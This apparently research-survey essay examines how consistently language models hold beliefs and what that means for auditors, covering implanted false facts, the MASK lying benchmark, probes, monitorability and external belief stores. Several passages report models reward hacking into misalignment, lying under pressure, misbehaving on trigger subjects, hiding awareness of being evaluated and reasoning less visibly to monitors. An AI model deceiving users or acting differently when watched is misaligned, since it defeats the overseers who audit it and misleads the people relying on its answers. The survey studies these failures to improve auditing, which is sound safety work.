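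The best evidence that containment can be beneficial comes from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), which tried to tie falsehoods to a prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts. They put a tag stating the falsehood before each document, so that the model would learn to believe whatever appeared in the tag. Given a new falsehood in the tag, the trained model acted on it in 86 percent of answers to simple questions, compared with 9 percent for the original model. For comparison, they trained other models on one falsehood each, without a tag.

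They then tested whether the training had damaged the models' ability to tell real things from invented ones. They asked each model whether various things were real or fictional, and subtracted the average probability it gave to "real" for invented things, such as the "Ondari River", from the average for real things. By this measure, the model with the tag kept most of the original model's ability, even though it had trained on thousands of falsehoods. The models without a tag did worse, although each had learned only one falsehood.

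The tag may not be the only reason the model kept its judgement, since the model also trained on true facts and on ordinary questions answered by the original model. When a user questioned an answer and said that authoritative sources contradicted it, the model with the tag also gave up the falsehood more often than the models that had learned it without one. That would be useful when the belief is false, but a true belief confined to a tag would presumably be just as easy to dislodge.

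### When corrections fail to spread

The main objection to dividing beliefs is that the boundaries also block corrections. The participants who read about the warehouse fire remembered the correction but often reasoned as if they had never seen it. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, a person can resolve a contradiction by moving one of the beliefs to another fragment. The person still holds the moved belief, but it has fewer connections and comes to mind less often.

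Duplicate copies make a false belief harder to correct. Suppose the belief has copies in five fragments and a correction has a 90 percent chance of reaching each one independently. The chance that it reaches all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so at least one false copy survives about 41 percent of the time. Bendaña and Mandelbaum use copies to explain why people are so reluctant to think badly of themselves. They suppose that nearly every fragment contains the belief that one is a good or intelligent person, so no single piece of evidence can remove it. But people also want to think well of themselves, which would explain the reluctance without any copies.

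For a language model, talk of copies is mostly an analogy, because nobody has shown that its weights hold the same belief in several separate places, some of which a correction could miss. But direct editing shows what an isolated correction would look like. If a developer edited a model to correct the oven temperature from 450°F to 350°F, the model might state the new figure and still base its maintenance budget on the old one. The edited falsehoods in *Believe It or Not* did little harm elsewhere because the model had barely absorbed them, so a true correction absorbed just as poorly would also do little good elsewhere.

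Training on documents spreads a correction more widely, but an older association can still survive it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent the emergent misalignment that can develop when a model learns reward hacking. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented this kind of cheating as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then endorsed reward hacking, applied this view in related situations and defended it in debate. The belief was deep by most of the behavioural standards in *Believe It or Not*.

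The researchers then trained the model on coding problems that rewarded cheating. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. The belief had not changed what the model learned from cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the misalignment. Documents could steer later learning when they created a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical view, instead of replacing an old one.

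The new belief and the old association may have been separate, and the later training may have drawn on the old one. Jose and Stastny suspect instead that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment. Either way, a belief can influence a wide range of answers without influencing what the model learns next, so the tests in *Believe It or Not* may overstate how far an implanted belief has spread.

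### Whether to make models more coherent

If division blocks corrections and lets bad behaviour return, developers might try to remove it. *llm coherentization as an obvious low hanging fruit to try*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens with a proposal to do so through consistency training on reworded prompts. The proposal's author hopes this would make a model's character more predictable and less like a collection of masks that each appear only in certain kinds of interaction. The author also fears that future systems may unify their values by themselves in some disastrous way, and would prefer them to become coherent gradually, while people can still notice problems early.

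One respondent doubts that the training would change anything deeper than the wording of answers, and suggests training a small model on reworded prompts that include no jailbreaks, then testing whether it resists jailbreaks better. The respondent also distinguishes consistency within a conversation from consistency across conversations, which may need different methods. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* proposes a different goal, a model whose beliefs roughly obey the laws of probability. A model could meet that standard and still show a different character in different settings, or have a stable character but hold beliefs that violate those laws.

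Another participant objects that future AI systems will be dangerous largely because they are coherent. Making models coherent sooner would let researchers study the danger earlier but would also bring it about earlier. This participant would therefore use the method to build research models, but not to fix jailbreaks or emergent misalignment in products.

The fishing-trip experiment, in which a model that seemed harmless behaved badly when a particular subject came up, gives some support to the hope of removing masks. Making the model's behaviour uniform would help if it became harmless on every subject, but it could also become harmful on every subject. The worry about capability is also reasonable, because a model that cannot apply what it knows, such as that a computer needs electricity, will fail at harmful plans as well as useful ones. But such failures are a poor safeguard, because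 developers have strong commercial reasons to eliminate them.

The two sides also partly mean different things by coherence. A model that gives the same answer about aspirin in every conversation need not have a lasting goal, and the most serious worries are about systems that pursue one. Consistent factual beliefs would make such a system more effective without giving it the goal. Researchers could measure how much this matters by training a model to be consistent on factual questions only, then testing whether it gets better at long harmful tasks in a simulated environment and whether it still misbehaves when cues from its earlier training appear.

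## Whether inconsistent answers make a system harder to audit

An auditor usually wants to know what a model treats as true, whether it reports this honestly, and how it will behave in untested situations. If irrelevant details in the context can change the model's answers, a limited set of tests seems to be a poor guide to any of these.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the related term "monitorability" for how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. According to the primer, researchers still know little about how well many monitoring techniques work. An auditor can draw on the model's answers, its written reasoning and its internal activations, and inconsistency causes different problems for each.

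### How many answers an auditor has to check

Suppose a model normally warns that two medicines are dangerous together, but in a share *p* of contexts it says they are safe. The auditor doesn't know which contexts these are, so they ask the question in *n* contexts picked at random. The chance that all *n* tests miss the wrong answer is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the wrong answer at least once, the auditor has to bring this down to 0.05 or less, which requires

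$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

| Share of contexts that flip the answer | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | 9 |
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

For small shares, the number of tests is roughly 3 divided by *p*. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot gets this question 100,000 times a year, even a share of 0.1 percent means that about 100 customers will get the dangerous answer.

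These numbers are for a single question. Checking 1,000 questions at the 1 percent level takes 299,000 tests, and if all 1,000 answers flipped in 1 percent of contexts, the auditor would still expect to miss about 50 of them. The calculation also assumes that an affected context always flips the answer. If it flips the answer only half the time, the auditor needs 598 tests per question instead of 299.

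An auditor can therefore detect inconsistency quickly in a very inconsistent model, but may miss it even in a long audit if the model is almost always consistent. After a few dozen tests, the auditor may know that a model gives the dangerous answer about 30 percent of the time but not which customers will get it. To work that out, the auditor has to find what the affected contexts have in common.

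Consistency saves an auditor work only when the auditor already has reason to expect it, for example because the model has answered thousands of similar questions consistently. One test per question would be enough for a perfectly consistent model, but the auditor can't know in advance that a model is perfectly consistent, and finding out takes as many tests as auditing an inconsistent one.

All of this holds only if the test contexts resemble real use. In the fishing-trip experiment described earlier, a model passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a particular subject came up. Suppose such a subject changes the model's answer and appears in 1 percent of real conversations but only one in 10,000 test prompts. An auditor who runs 299 tests then has a 97 percent chance of missing it. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce that chance very slowly, and wouldn't help at all if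 the model behaved differently whenever it detected a test.

Auditors can do better than random sampling when they suspect which conditions make answers inconsistent. If they suspect long conversations, and the answer flips in 20 percent of them, testing 14 gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one flip. If they see none, they can be more confident about long conversations but have learned little about other conditions.

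### Telling a lie from an unstable belief

An auditor who finds two conflicting answers may want to know whether one of them was a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made to get someone to accept it as true. A model that wrongly believes two medicines are safe together, and says so, is inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues argue that many earlier honesty tests measured only accuracy, so models looked more honest as they learned more facts.

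The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of which are kept private to check whether developers have trained on the rest. Each example concerns a question with a verifiable answer, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020. Human-written "pressure prompts" give the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance by asking it to supply a flattering statistic, continue a draft that already contains an error, or stand by something false it said earlier. The intent to mislead comes from the scenario, and the benchmark doesn't test for it separately.

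To find out what the model believes, Ren and colleagues ask about the proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. A second language model then reads the replies and records which answer, if any, each one commits to. When the unpressured replies disagree with one another, or the model doesn't know, the benchmark records "no belief", and the example can't count as a lie. Evasive replies under pressure don't count as lies either. Ren and colleagues also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final verdicts matched the automatic ones in 86.4 percent of cases.

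Larger models passed the belief checks more often. Ren and colleagues take this as further support for the view that such models have beliefs, but larger models have also learned more answers, and a model can more easily repeat an answer it has learned. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The honesty score behind that correlation is the share of examples without a lie, so lacking stable beliefs raises a model's score. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest lying rate of any model tested, 13.1 percent, compared with 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.5 percent for GPT-4o. But Llama told the truth in only 13.9 percent of examples, and Claude in 47.6 percent. Among examples where the model either lied or told the truth, Llama lied in 49 percent and Claude in 36 percent. When Ren and colleagues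 left out the examples without a stable belief, the negative correlation between computing power and honesty weakened but did not disappear.

The belief checks are also fairly easy to pass. A model that gives the less common of two answers in 10 percent of runs will give three matching replies 73 percent of the time. All the unpressured questions come with the same plain instruction, "You are a helpful assistant". The checks therefore test whether a belief stays the same across repeated and some related questions, but not whether it stays the same when the context changes.

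A pressure prompt changes the context a great deal. If a role in the prompt changes what the model treats as true, the model may be sincere in that conversation, but the MASK benchmark will still classify its statement as a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding obvious fiction and prompts that claim to offer new evidence. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements with the pressure removed, and its replies agreed with the benchmark's classification in 83.6 percent of cases. This is some evidence that the benchmark detects real lies, but a model whose belief had changed with the role and then changed back would also disown its earlier statement. That is a real possibility, because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's credence depends partly on the reasoning in a particular conversation.

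When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times instead of once, the share of examples in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once rose from 26.6 to 42.1 percent, so a single run would miss more than a third of the prompts that sometimes produced a lie. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce a lie, ten runs would have found at least one in about 95 percent of examples. The lies must have been concentrated in certain prompts, which gives an auditor a pattern to look for.

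These scores are for models released by early 2025, and developers have since become better at training models to avoid such failures. Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, still name MASK as a public benchmark for deception. They built AI agents on Claude Opus 4.8 that devised training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, both on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and in long simulated conversations. These methods also outperformed those devised by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

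A model's lying rate falls if it tells the truth more often, but also if it becomes evasive or its beliefs become less stable, so an auditor who sees a low rate should still check why it is low. Reporting all four outcomes separately (honest, lying, evasive and no belief) would show the reason.

### What written reasons can add

A model's stated reasons could save an auditor many tests. Suppose a model writes that it called the two medicines safe because the user was a doctor who could monitor the patient. The auditor can then test prompts in which the user is a doctor, rather than waiting for one to turn up in a random sample. When two runs give conflicting answers, the auditor can also compare their reasoning to find where it diverged.

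This works only if the stated reason is what led to the answer, and in Freedman and Toni's experiments it often wasn't. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that the reasoning models write out before they answer is a promising source of evidence about whether a model intends to misbehave, though some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. They also warn that this evidence may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

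There are signs that inconsistent answers are getting harder to audit. Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, it may give two conflicting answers with no visible difference in the reasoning behind them.

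### Reading beliefs from activations

Unstable answers would matter less if auditors could read what a model treats as true directly from its activations, but they would first need to know that those readings are stable. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested the stability of both readings and answers in 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth).

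The method relies on statements that are neither true nor false. Some are about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others are about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk, that should not appear in any model's training data. P-StaT treats one of these groups as if it were true and counts how many true statements a model then stops accepting, which Dies and colleagues call retractions.

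They did this in two ways. For the internal test, they retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. For the behavioural test, they put 100 such statements before a question that asked the model whether a real fact was true, false or neither. They report retractions as a share of all the true statements tested, with a maximum of 32.7 percent for the probes and 36.3 percent for the answers. But many of those statements were not classed as true to begin with, so the table shows retractions as a percentage of the ones that were.

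| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Answers, invented | Answers, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 2 | 0.4 | 59 | 43 |
| Medical uses of drugs | 6 | 0.8 | 66 | 60 |
| Definitions of words | 47 | 6 | 53 | 45 |

Invented statements caused more retractions than fictional ones in every row, for both probes and answers. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar material destabilises a model's judgement of truth the most. Invented statements also resembled factual ones more closely in the activations than fictional statements did. A model seems to have learned that Bikini Bottom is fictional, but to represent Norminsk, an invented place, much like a real city.

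For an auditor, the most striking figures are those for cities, where the probe lost 2 percent of the truths and the answers lost 59 percent. The experiment can't show whether the models still believed the facts when they answered badly, because the probes were applied to each statement on its own, without the 100 sentences that disturbed the answers. Retraining a probe also changes the measuring instrument, not the model. A better test would apply one fixed probe to the same statement with and without the added sentences.

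The behavioural figures also have weaknesses. Dies and colleagues used a baseline with no added text, so some of the retractions may have happened because 100 sentences of any kind came before the question. The models also handled the question format poorly. Even without added text, they accepted only 61 percent of the true statements about cities, while the probes classified 94 percent of them as true. The gap between invented and fictional statements is more reliable than either figure alone, because the format and the number of sentences were the same for both.

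Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, looked for contradictions in models' activations. They started from the label-free probing method of Burns and colleagues and gave 16 models pairs of opposed statements, one harmful and one safe. In one pair, the harmful statement was that women are too emotional to lead, and the safe one was that women are effective leaders in many fields. They added "Yes" or "No" after each statement, making four inputs per pair, and the probe scored each input between 0 and 1.

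One of their measures, the Contradiction Index, is high when a model seems to accept both statements or reject both. With $s$ for the safe statement and $h$ for the harmful one, it is

$$CI = p(s, \text{yes}) \cdot p(h, \text{yes}) + p(s, \text{no}) \cdot p(h, \text{no})$$

When the probe's "Yes" and "No" scores for each statement add up to 1, "Yes" scores of 0.85 for the safe statement and 0.88 for the harmful one give an index of 0.77. "Yes" scores of 0.92 and 0.14 give an index of 0.20. A second measure, Polar Consistency, compares agreement with a statement to rejection of its opposite, and is close to zero when the two match.

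To check that the measures respond to meaning, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so that the paired statements were no longer opposites. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the replacement changed the Contradiction Index by 0.32 on average. Switching between pairs that differed by a "not" and pairs with freer wording changed it by only 0.07. Models trained to follow instructions tended to have fewer internal contradictions. Smaller models were harder to assess because few of their layers separated safe statements from harmful ones.

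However, low contradiction doesn't show whether a model accepts safe or harmful statements. The researchers illustrate their measures with simulated scores for two imaginary models, one of each kind. The Contradiction Index is 0.17 for the safe model and 0.20 for the harmful one, and Polar Consistency is near zero for both.

The method of Burns and colleagues makes this problem worse. As long as a statement's "Yes" and "No" scores add up to 1, replacing every score with 1 minus itself satisfies the training objective equally well. Without labels, training doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the probe could make either imaginary model look like the other. An auditor can determine which end is which by using some statements whose truth is known, but the method then needs labels.

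### Why probes need behavioural tests

Even an accurate probe may not find beliefs. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that people sometimes act on a claim without believing it. For the length of a trial, for example, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. Philosophers call this acceptance. It depends on what is at stake in a given context, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. If a probe finds "the client is innocent" represented as true in one setting, the result could reflect either belief or acceptance. It also doesn't distinguish a single belief from a fragmented one that takes a different form in each context.

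Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from behaviour in varied settings and to use probes alongside it. They list four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much earlier conversation is in its context. They borrow an example from neuroscience. Researchers first applied electrical signals to the whole body of weakly electric fish, and learned about how the fish respond to one another. They tried narrower signals only after watching the fish catch prey, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they had missed.

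The earlier experiments with implanted falsehoods support this argument. Ordinary truth probes classified falsehoods from a prompt as true, yet the models often gave them up when challenged, as one would expect of acceptance. But the argument applies mainly to probes that researchers use in a single setting. An auditor can read the activations in many contexts, and the role-play experiments combined probe scores with challenges and follow-up questions, much as Friedman and Duede recommend.

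Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural tests have limits too. They want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. By that standard, 299 correct answers in a row are a fairly severe test of the claim that the wrong answer appears in fewer than 1 percent of contexts like those tested, but they don't test how the model behaves in other kinds of context. Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and regard the resulting slow progress as a virtue.

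Internal evidence is most useful when a model's behaviour in tests is least likely to carry over to real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was in an evaluation but didn't say so. An auditor who read only the model's answers could not have known that those tests might be unlike real use.

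The training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey writes that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly because outputs and written reasoning may reveal less. His team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward safety work that can produce results within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year earlier.

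### Contradictions as evidence

Inconsistency may help an auditor as well as hinder one, just as contradictions help a lawyer cross-examining a witness or police officers interviewing two suspects separately. Wu and colleagues compared C3 to a cross-examination for this reason. On this view, a system that is always wrong in the same way is much harder to catch than one that contradicts itself.

Contradictory answers prove that a model has made an error, even if the auditor doesn't know which answer is correct. If a model says in 30 percent of contexts that two medicines are safe together and in 70 percent that they are not, it is wrong at least 30 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct. If the model always gives the same answer, the auditor can't detect errors this way, even though the model may be wrong every time.

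Tests for lying also depend on contradictions. MASK detects a lie when a model's answer under pressure contradicts its answer to neutral questions. A model that told the same lie in both cases would pass the belief checks, and MASK would record it as honest but mistaken. If nobody knew the correct answer, MASK would not record a mistake either.

If this argument is right, consistency training is risky when it removes contradictions without making the answers more truthful, because auditors lose a warning sign and users gain nothing. Developers could reduce the risk by also letting auditors question the model as it was before the training, since its contradictions would show which of the later answers to check more closely.

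A contradiction is weaker evidence of lying in a language model than in a human witness. An honest witness draws on one memory of the event, so a serious contradiction suggests a lie. Language models contradict themselves for many reasons other than dishonesty, including random sampling and unrelated text in the context, such as a recipe. Suppose honest models contradict themselves on 20 percent of questions and dishonest ones on 30 percent. One contradiction then multiplies the odds of dishonesty by only 1.5, though it is still good evidence that the model is unreliable on that question.

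The argument also conflates two goals of an auditor, predicting a model's answers and finding out whether they are right. A model that always wrongly calls the medicines safe is easy to predict, and a pharmacist can spot the mistake from a single answer. If the model contradicts itself, an auditor can tell without a pharmacist that at least one answer is wrong, but the model is harder to predict even with a pharmacist's help. How much an audit suffers from inconsistency therefore depends on how often the auditor can find the correct answer by other means.

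### Three models under audit

Three hypothetical models answer customers' questions about two medicines that are dangerous together. The first always warns of the danger. The second always says the medicines are safe together. The third gives the correct warning in 97 percent of contexts and says they are safe together in the other 3 percent.

| Audit method | Consistent and truthful | Consistent and false | Inconsistent |
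|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions, correct answer unknown | The same answer every time | The same answer every time | A contradiction, though 20 tests have a 54 percent chance of missing it |
| Repeated questions, correct answer known | No errors | An error on the first test | An error, with the same chance of missing it |
| Written reasons | Reasons that a pharmacist can confirm | A false premise, or an invented reason if the model is lying | Possibly the detail that changed the answer |
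| MASK | Honest and accurate | Honest and inaccurate | Usually honest and accurate, occasionally a lie or "no belief" |
| Contradiction Index | Low | Low | Low, unless the auditor happens to test an affected context |
| Truth probe trained on known facts | The warning registers as true | The warning registers as false if the model is mistaken, and as true if it is lying | Possibly whether the belief changes along with the answer |

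Someone who doesn't know the correct answer can't distinguish the truthful model from the false one by repeating questions or using the Contradiction Index. A pharmacist, who knows the answer, can do so immediately. The inconsistent model is harder for the pharmacist to catch. It gives the dangerous answer to 3 in every 100 customers, so it will pass a 20-question check more often than not.

A truth probe is the only method in the table that might distinguish a mistaken model from one that lies in every context. It would need to be more accurate than the probes described so far, which respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds. For example, the claim that two common medicines are safe together sounds plausible, so a probe might classify it as true even if the model represents it as false.

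Auditors can combine the methods when they know only some of the correct answers. On questions with known answers, they can measure how often the model's consistent answers are wrong. On the other questions, they can use contradictions to calculate a minimum error rate, then add an estimate of consistent errors based on the known questions. If 4 percent of the consistent answers about well-studied medicines are wrong, a similar share might be wrong for medicines that few people have studied. The share could easily be higher, because questions with known answers tend to be easier and the model has probably seen many of them in training.

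## Designing a separate store for beliefs

A language model's weights contain no readable list of claims, so an auditor who wants to know what the model believes has to question it or interpret its activations. Some developers therefore keep claims outside the network, in a database that people can search and edit without retraining the model. How much this helps depends on how the system handles conflicting entries and whether the model bases its answers on the database.

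### BeliefBank

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built an early system of this kind around Macaw, a question-answering model whose parameters they left unchanged. The system stored each of Macaw's yes-or-no answers as a sentence marked true or false, weighted by Macaw's confidence. It also had 2,612 weighted rules, such as "if something is a dog, it has a tail".

After each batch of questions, a program called a constraint solver resolved conflicts by choosing which answers to change and which rules to break, keeping the total weight of those answers and rules as low as possible. The system could also add three related beliefs to a new question before passing it to Macaw. With no added beliefs, Macaw answered that a swallow has gills, but it answered that a swallow has none when the question included the belief that a swallow is not a fish.

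The test consisted of 12,525 true or false statements about 85 animals and plants, in ten batches. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the system accepts. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers obey. The table gives both as percentages after the last batch.

| System | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
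|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

On its own, Macaw accepted about 98 percent of the true statements, but only about 54 percent of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. A solver is well suited to correcting such errors, because a model that accepts too many statements soon contradicts itself.

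The test also favoured the solver, because Kassner and colleagues labelled some statements by hand and derived the other labels from the same rules that the solver enforced. Answers that obeyed the rules were therefore more likely to match the answer key. The gain in accuracy would probably be smaller on questions that the rules fit less well.

### How a solver can discard the truth

Suppose the store contains "a swallow is a bird" with a weight of 0.9 and "a swallow is a fish" with a weight of 0.6. The rule that nothing is both a bird and a fish has a weight of 1.0. The solver has four options.

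| Option | Cost | Cost with the first two weights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Drop "a swallow is a fish" | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Drop "a swallow is a bird" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Keep both and break the rule | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drop both | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The solver drops the fish belief with the original weights, but if the weights are swapped, it drops the bird belief and keeps a false one. The store is equally consistent in both cases. The solver improves accuracy only if the model tends to be more confident in its true answers than in its false ones.

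Other beliefs in the store can keep a true belief from being dropped. Suppose the store with the swapped weights also contains "a swallow has feathers", with a weight of 0.8, and a rule that anything with feathers is a bird, with a weight of 0.7. Dropping the belief that a swallow is a bird now also breaks this rule, which raises the penalty to 1.3. The penalty for dropping the belief that it is a fish is still 0.9, which is again the lowest.

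Related beliefs can also overturn a correct answer. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also believed that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked such traits to cats. Together they outweighed the correct answer, and the solver changed it to "a rat is a cat". Reminders could also cause errors. After Macaw wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, a reminder of this answer led it to say that a poodle is not a dog, although it had previously said that it was.

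People can at least find and correct such errors in an explicit store. In a brief test, a person corrected all the false beliefs after the first batch, about six on average. Final accuracy and consistency each rose by 2 points, excluding the corrected answers.

### Truth maintenance and belief revision

BeliefBank draws on research much older than language models. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) traces this research from the practical systems of the 1970s to the formal theories that followed.

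Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system marked each belief as IN (accepted) or OUT (not accepted) and linked it to the beliefs that justified it. If the belief that swallows have feathers depended only on the belief that they are birds, giving up the second would put the first OUT as well. The first would stay IN if the system also had a report of someone finding a swallow's feather. When the system found a contradiction, it followed the links back to the assumptions responsible, instead of undoing its most recent steps first.

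Johan de Kleer's 1986 assumption-based truth maintenance system kept several sets of assumptions available at once. It labelled each belief with the sets that supported it and listed the sets that led to contradictions. An engineer could then ask what would follow if a battery had failed, or if a switch had, without restarting the system each time.

These systems provided a procedure but no general standard for judging the result. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson supplied one in 1985, and their theory, AGM, takes its name from their initials. It requires a revised set of beliefs to include the new claim and to be free of contradictions, unless the new claim contradicts itself. The revised set may also contain nothing that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the new claim together. If *K* is the original set and *α* the new claim, revision has two steps:

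$$K * \alpha = (K - \neg\alpha) + \alpha$$

To add a belief *α*, the system first removes enough beliefs that the remaining ones no longer imply that *α* is false. It then adds *α* and everything that follows from it.

AGM does not say which beliefs to give up. Almeida and Casals give the example of someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two men are compatriots. The person then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. They must give up at least one of the three beliefs, and to choose, they need a ranking of how firmly they hold each one. AGM gives little guidance on how to get this ranking. BeliefBank gets it from the weights, so the solver discards true beliefs when the weights are wrong.

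AGM is hard to apply directly to a chatbot, partly because it requires a set of beliefs to contain everything that follows from it logically, which makes the set infinite. Many later theorists therefore work with belief bases, which are finite lists of claims that don't have to include all their logical consequences. A program can derive those consequences when it needs them. A belief base also preserves the difference between what the system learned directly and what it inferred, which an AGM belief set loses.

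The other feature is that AGM always accepts new information. A chatbot that followed it strictly would have to accept any user's claim that a dangerous combination of medicines was safe. In non-prioritized revision, the system can reject a new claim or accept only part of it, depending on how credible the claim is.

Developers have started to apply these ideas to language models. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) presents Kumiho, a memory that follows formal rules for belief revision and keeps earlier versions of what it stores.

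### Moving facts out of the weights

BeliefBank held a corrected copy of Macaw's beliefs, while the originals remained in the model's weights. A more radical approach is to keep facts out of the weights from the start. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) used a program to mark specific facts in Wikipedia text, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and collected 54.6 million of them in a database. During pretraining, their models learned to write a database query wherever such a fact was needed. The training did not reward predicting the fact itself, so it did little to make the models memorise it.

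*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method. Its store contains about 240 million phrases from Wikipedia, each linked to its source document. The model searches the store with its activations instead of a written query. The table compares this model with an ordinary one of the same size (360 million parameters) trained on the same text. The last column shows the new model's results with its access to the store blocked. All figures are percentages.

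| Benchmark | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (difficult factual questions) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (less popular subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |

On the first three benchmarks, most of the correct answers depended on the store. On T-REx, the model still completed more than a quarter of the statements without it, which means the weights must hold some facts or at least support good guesses. So an auditor who deletes an entry can't assume that the model no longer believes the claim. Deletion did work well, however, in a standard test of forgetting. After Feldman and colleagues removed the relevant entries, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's behaviour on that material from the behaviour of a model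 that had never learned it.

A network with a separate store may not use it. This happened to some extent, since forcing the model to look something up before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points. But most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry. Fewer came from skipping the lookup, and the model rarely misused the right entry once it had retrieved it.

Searching with activations makes the system harder to audit in one respect, because an auditor can read the retrieved entry but not the query. Zhao and colleagues had their models write each query as readable text, but the newer system, which searches with activations, answered far more questions correctly.

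Neither system checks its entries against one another. If two documents give different dates for a battle, both dates can end up in the store, and the surrounding text may determine which one the model retrieves. The model could then contradict itself across contexts as an ordinary model does, although an auditor could find both entries. The experiments also used very small models and mostly tested Wikipedia-style facts, so it is uncertain how well the method would work at the scale of a commercial chatbot.

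### Withdrawing conclusions when their grounds fail

Software agents that work on a task for weeks usually keep notes, and a note can become false without anyone changing it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software publishing. An agent confirms that a code library passes its security checks and records the result. The library relies on a component signed with a digital key. Many conversations later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid, then asks the agent to publish the library. The agent finds its note that the library passed, which doesn't mention the key, and publishes the library.

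Their system, Tether, uses a form of truth maintenance to prevent this. When the agent records a result, a language model also records what the result depends on. Before the agent reads the result again, a program follows these dependencies through the whole store. If it reaches something that has failed or has a newer version, it shows the result as unsettled, and the agent can repeat the check.

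In simulated histories, an agent that kept its memory as a plain list of facts published 62 percent of the items that were unsafe because something they relied on had failed. With Tether, it published 0.3 percent and made 37 percent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. With Mem0, an existing memory system, the agent published 42 percent. With two others, A-Mem and Graphiti, it published about 9 percent, but only because it repeated most of the checks.

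An agent that could see an entire plain list of facts still published 25 percent of the unsafe items, so giving the model more to read was not enough to prevent unsafe publication. Discarding every recorded result after any failure was as safe as Tether but required 32 percent more checks.

Tether relies on someone stating what a result depends on during the conversation that produces it. When this happened, the language model recorded 99.8 percent of these links. The share of unsafe items that the agent published rose to between 9.4 and 22.1 percent when users mentioned the links in separate conversations.

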